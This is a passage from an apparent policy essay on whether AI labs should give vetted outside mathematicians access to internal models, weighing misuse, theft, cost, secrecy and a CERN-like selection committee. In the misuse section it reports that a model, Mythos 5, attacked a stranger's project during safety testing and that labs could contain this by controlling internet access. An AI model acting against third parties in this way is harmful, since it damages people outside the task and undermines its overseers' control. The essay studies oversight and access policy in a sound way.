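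Evaluators inside a lab would help the public and other governments more than they would help mathematicians. They would reduce the labs' monopoly on information about their internal models, which ordinary customers can't use. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI in October could have checked the company's statement that nearly every result came from one prompt to one agent against the logs.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones can. A law could address much of it by covering only companies that train models above a certain scale. A harder problem is that evaluators have the same reasons for caution as a lab's staff if the lab pays them or can send them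 home.

Under the US government's voluntary framework for testing models before release, officials learn things that outsiders don't. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The framework's timing also depends on a release date, so it might not cover a model that a company uses for research and never sells.

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Next Web noted that the signatories agreed on no deadlines or common limits on risk. Under the words "where appropriate", a company can also decide that an internal model, the kind outsiders know least about, doesn't need outside testing.

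### The labs' reasons, applied to a small scheme

Labs have good reasons not to give everyone their newest model, but those reasons are weaker against a limited scheme. For example, a lab could give 50 vetted researchers accounts on its own systems, monitor them as it monitors staff, and keep the weights on its servers. Labs have already given similar access when it suited them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

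**Misuse.** OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* notes that new mathematics may have a wide range of applications, and that the company is still working out how to deploy these abilities more widely. The obvious danger would be a method for breaking encryption. OpenAI has also held back a finished product for safety reasons, abandoning the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Vetting protects well against outsiders who intend harm, since only 50 people would have access and the lab would know their names, but it protects less well against a model that does harm by itself. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project while being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, which was about as trustworthy an outsider as a lab could find. A lab could, however, keep control of the model's internet access and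 filters.

Giving fifty outside researchers accounts on an internal model adds little to the risk of theft by a company's own staff, who may number in the thousands. A spy who steals a researcher's password can use the model only until somebody notices, whereas one who steals the model's weights can run it forever. Someone could also try to train a rival model on the answers, but that takes a large volume of text, which the lab would see. The risk grows if researchers want to examine the model's internal activity, but the lab could let them run their experiments on its servers and take out only the results.

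If each of the 50 researchers tried 100 problems at $200 per problem, roughly what OpenAI's August results cost, the total would be $1 million, a fifth of what OpenAI gave to the Simons program. But at customer prices, the two companies' combined $10 million would pay for only one search like the one for Navier–Stokes. Cost is therefore a good reason to ration very large runs, but not to refuse ordinary use.

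Protecting trade secrets is the most convincing reason for withholding access. People who use a model for a month learn what it can do, which competitors would like to know before its release. OpenAI would not even name the model behind its October papers. A lab could let participants publish their mathematics if they promised to keep quiet about the model, but leaving out the model's name and prompts would break AGMAI's rule. Anthropic's arrangement with METR offers a compromise. Anthropic redacted METR's report, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so.

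Even a lab's own staff can lose their jobs over alleged breaches of confidentiality. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of sending sensitive information to outsiders, including an external review group, without following the proper procedures. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, told the board they had acted within their role. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the internal records. Either way, outsiders who join a lab's access scheme need to know in advance what they may say and to whom, and a rule that the lab can reinterpret later would not protect them.

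Participants' own work would also be hard to keep secret, because everything they type would pass through the systems of a company that might be working on the same problem. Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI and the closed sessions in California show how little researchers trust the labs with their work. The lab could promise to keep no record of the mathematics and not to have its own agents work on a participant's problem for a fixed time, such as six months. Without records, misuse would be harder to detect, so an independent person might have to hold the logs.

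The scheme would probably fail for research on AI itself. A lab benefits from the publicity when an outsider proves a theorem with its model, but if an outsider uses the model to find a cheaper way to train models and publishes it, every competitor benefits too.

### Who would choose the 50

Martin Bridson's comparison with the Large Hadron Collider is most useful here because CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has decades of experience sharing one very expensive machine. Physicists who want to run an experiment submit a letter of intent and then increasingly detailed proposals, which a scientific committee reviews for CERN's research board. Physicists join one of the collaborations that build and run the collider's detectors and share the data, rather than booking their own time on the machine. The largest collaborations have thousands of members.

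An internal model needs much less rationing, since thousands of people can use it at once if there is enough compute. A committee would be unnecessary for $200 attempts but would make sense for choosing which questions deserve a multimillion-dollar search. A foundation such as Simons could run it so that the company didn't choose the questions. The company would still decide which model to offer and could withdraw it at any time.

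Having proposals reviewed would also be riskier for mathematicians than for physicists, because a reviewer could give a promising plan for a proof to an AI model that evening, whereas a rival's detector would take much longer to build. Applicants would want few reviewers and strict rules to stop them using what they read.

A slow process works for CERN because the collider lasts for decades. If a committee took four months to decide who could use an internal model, the applicant could often buy access to one at least as good by then.
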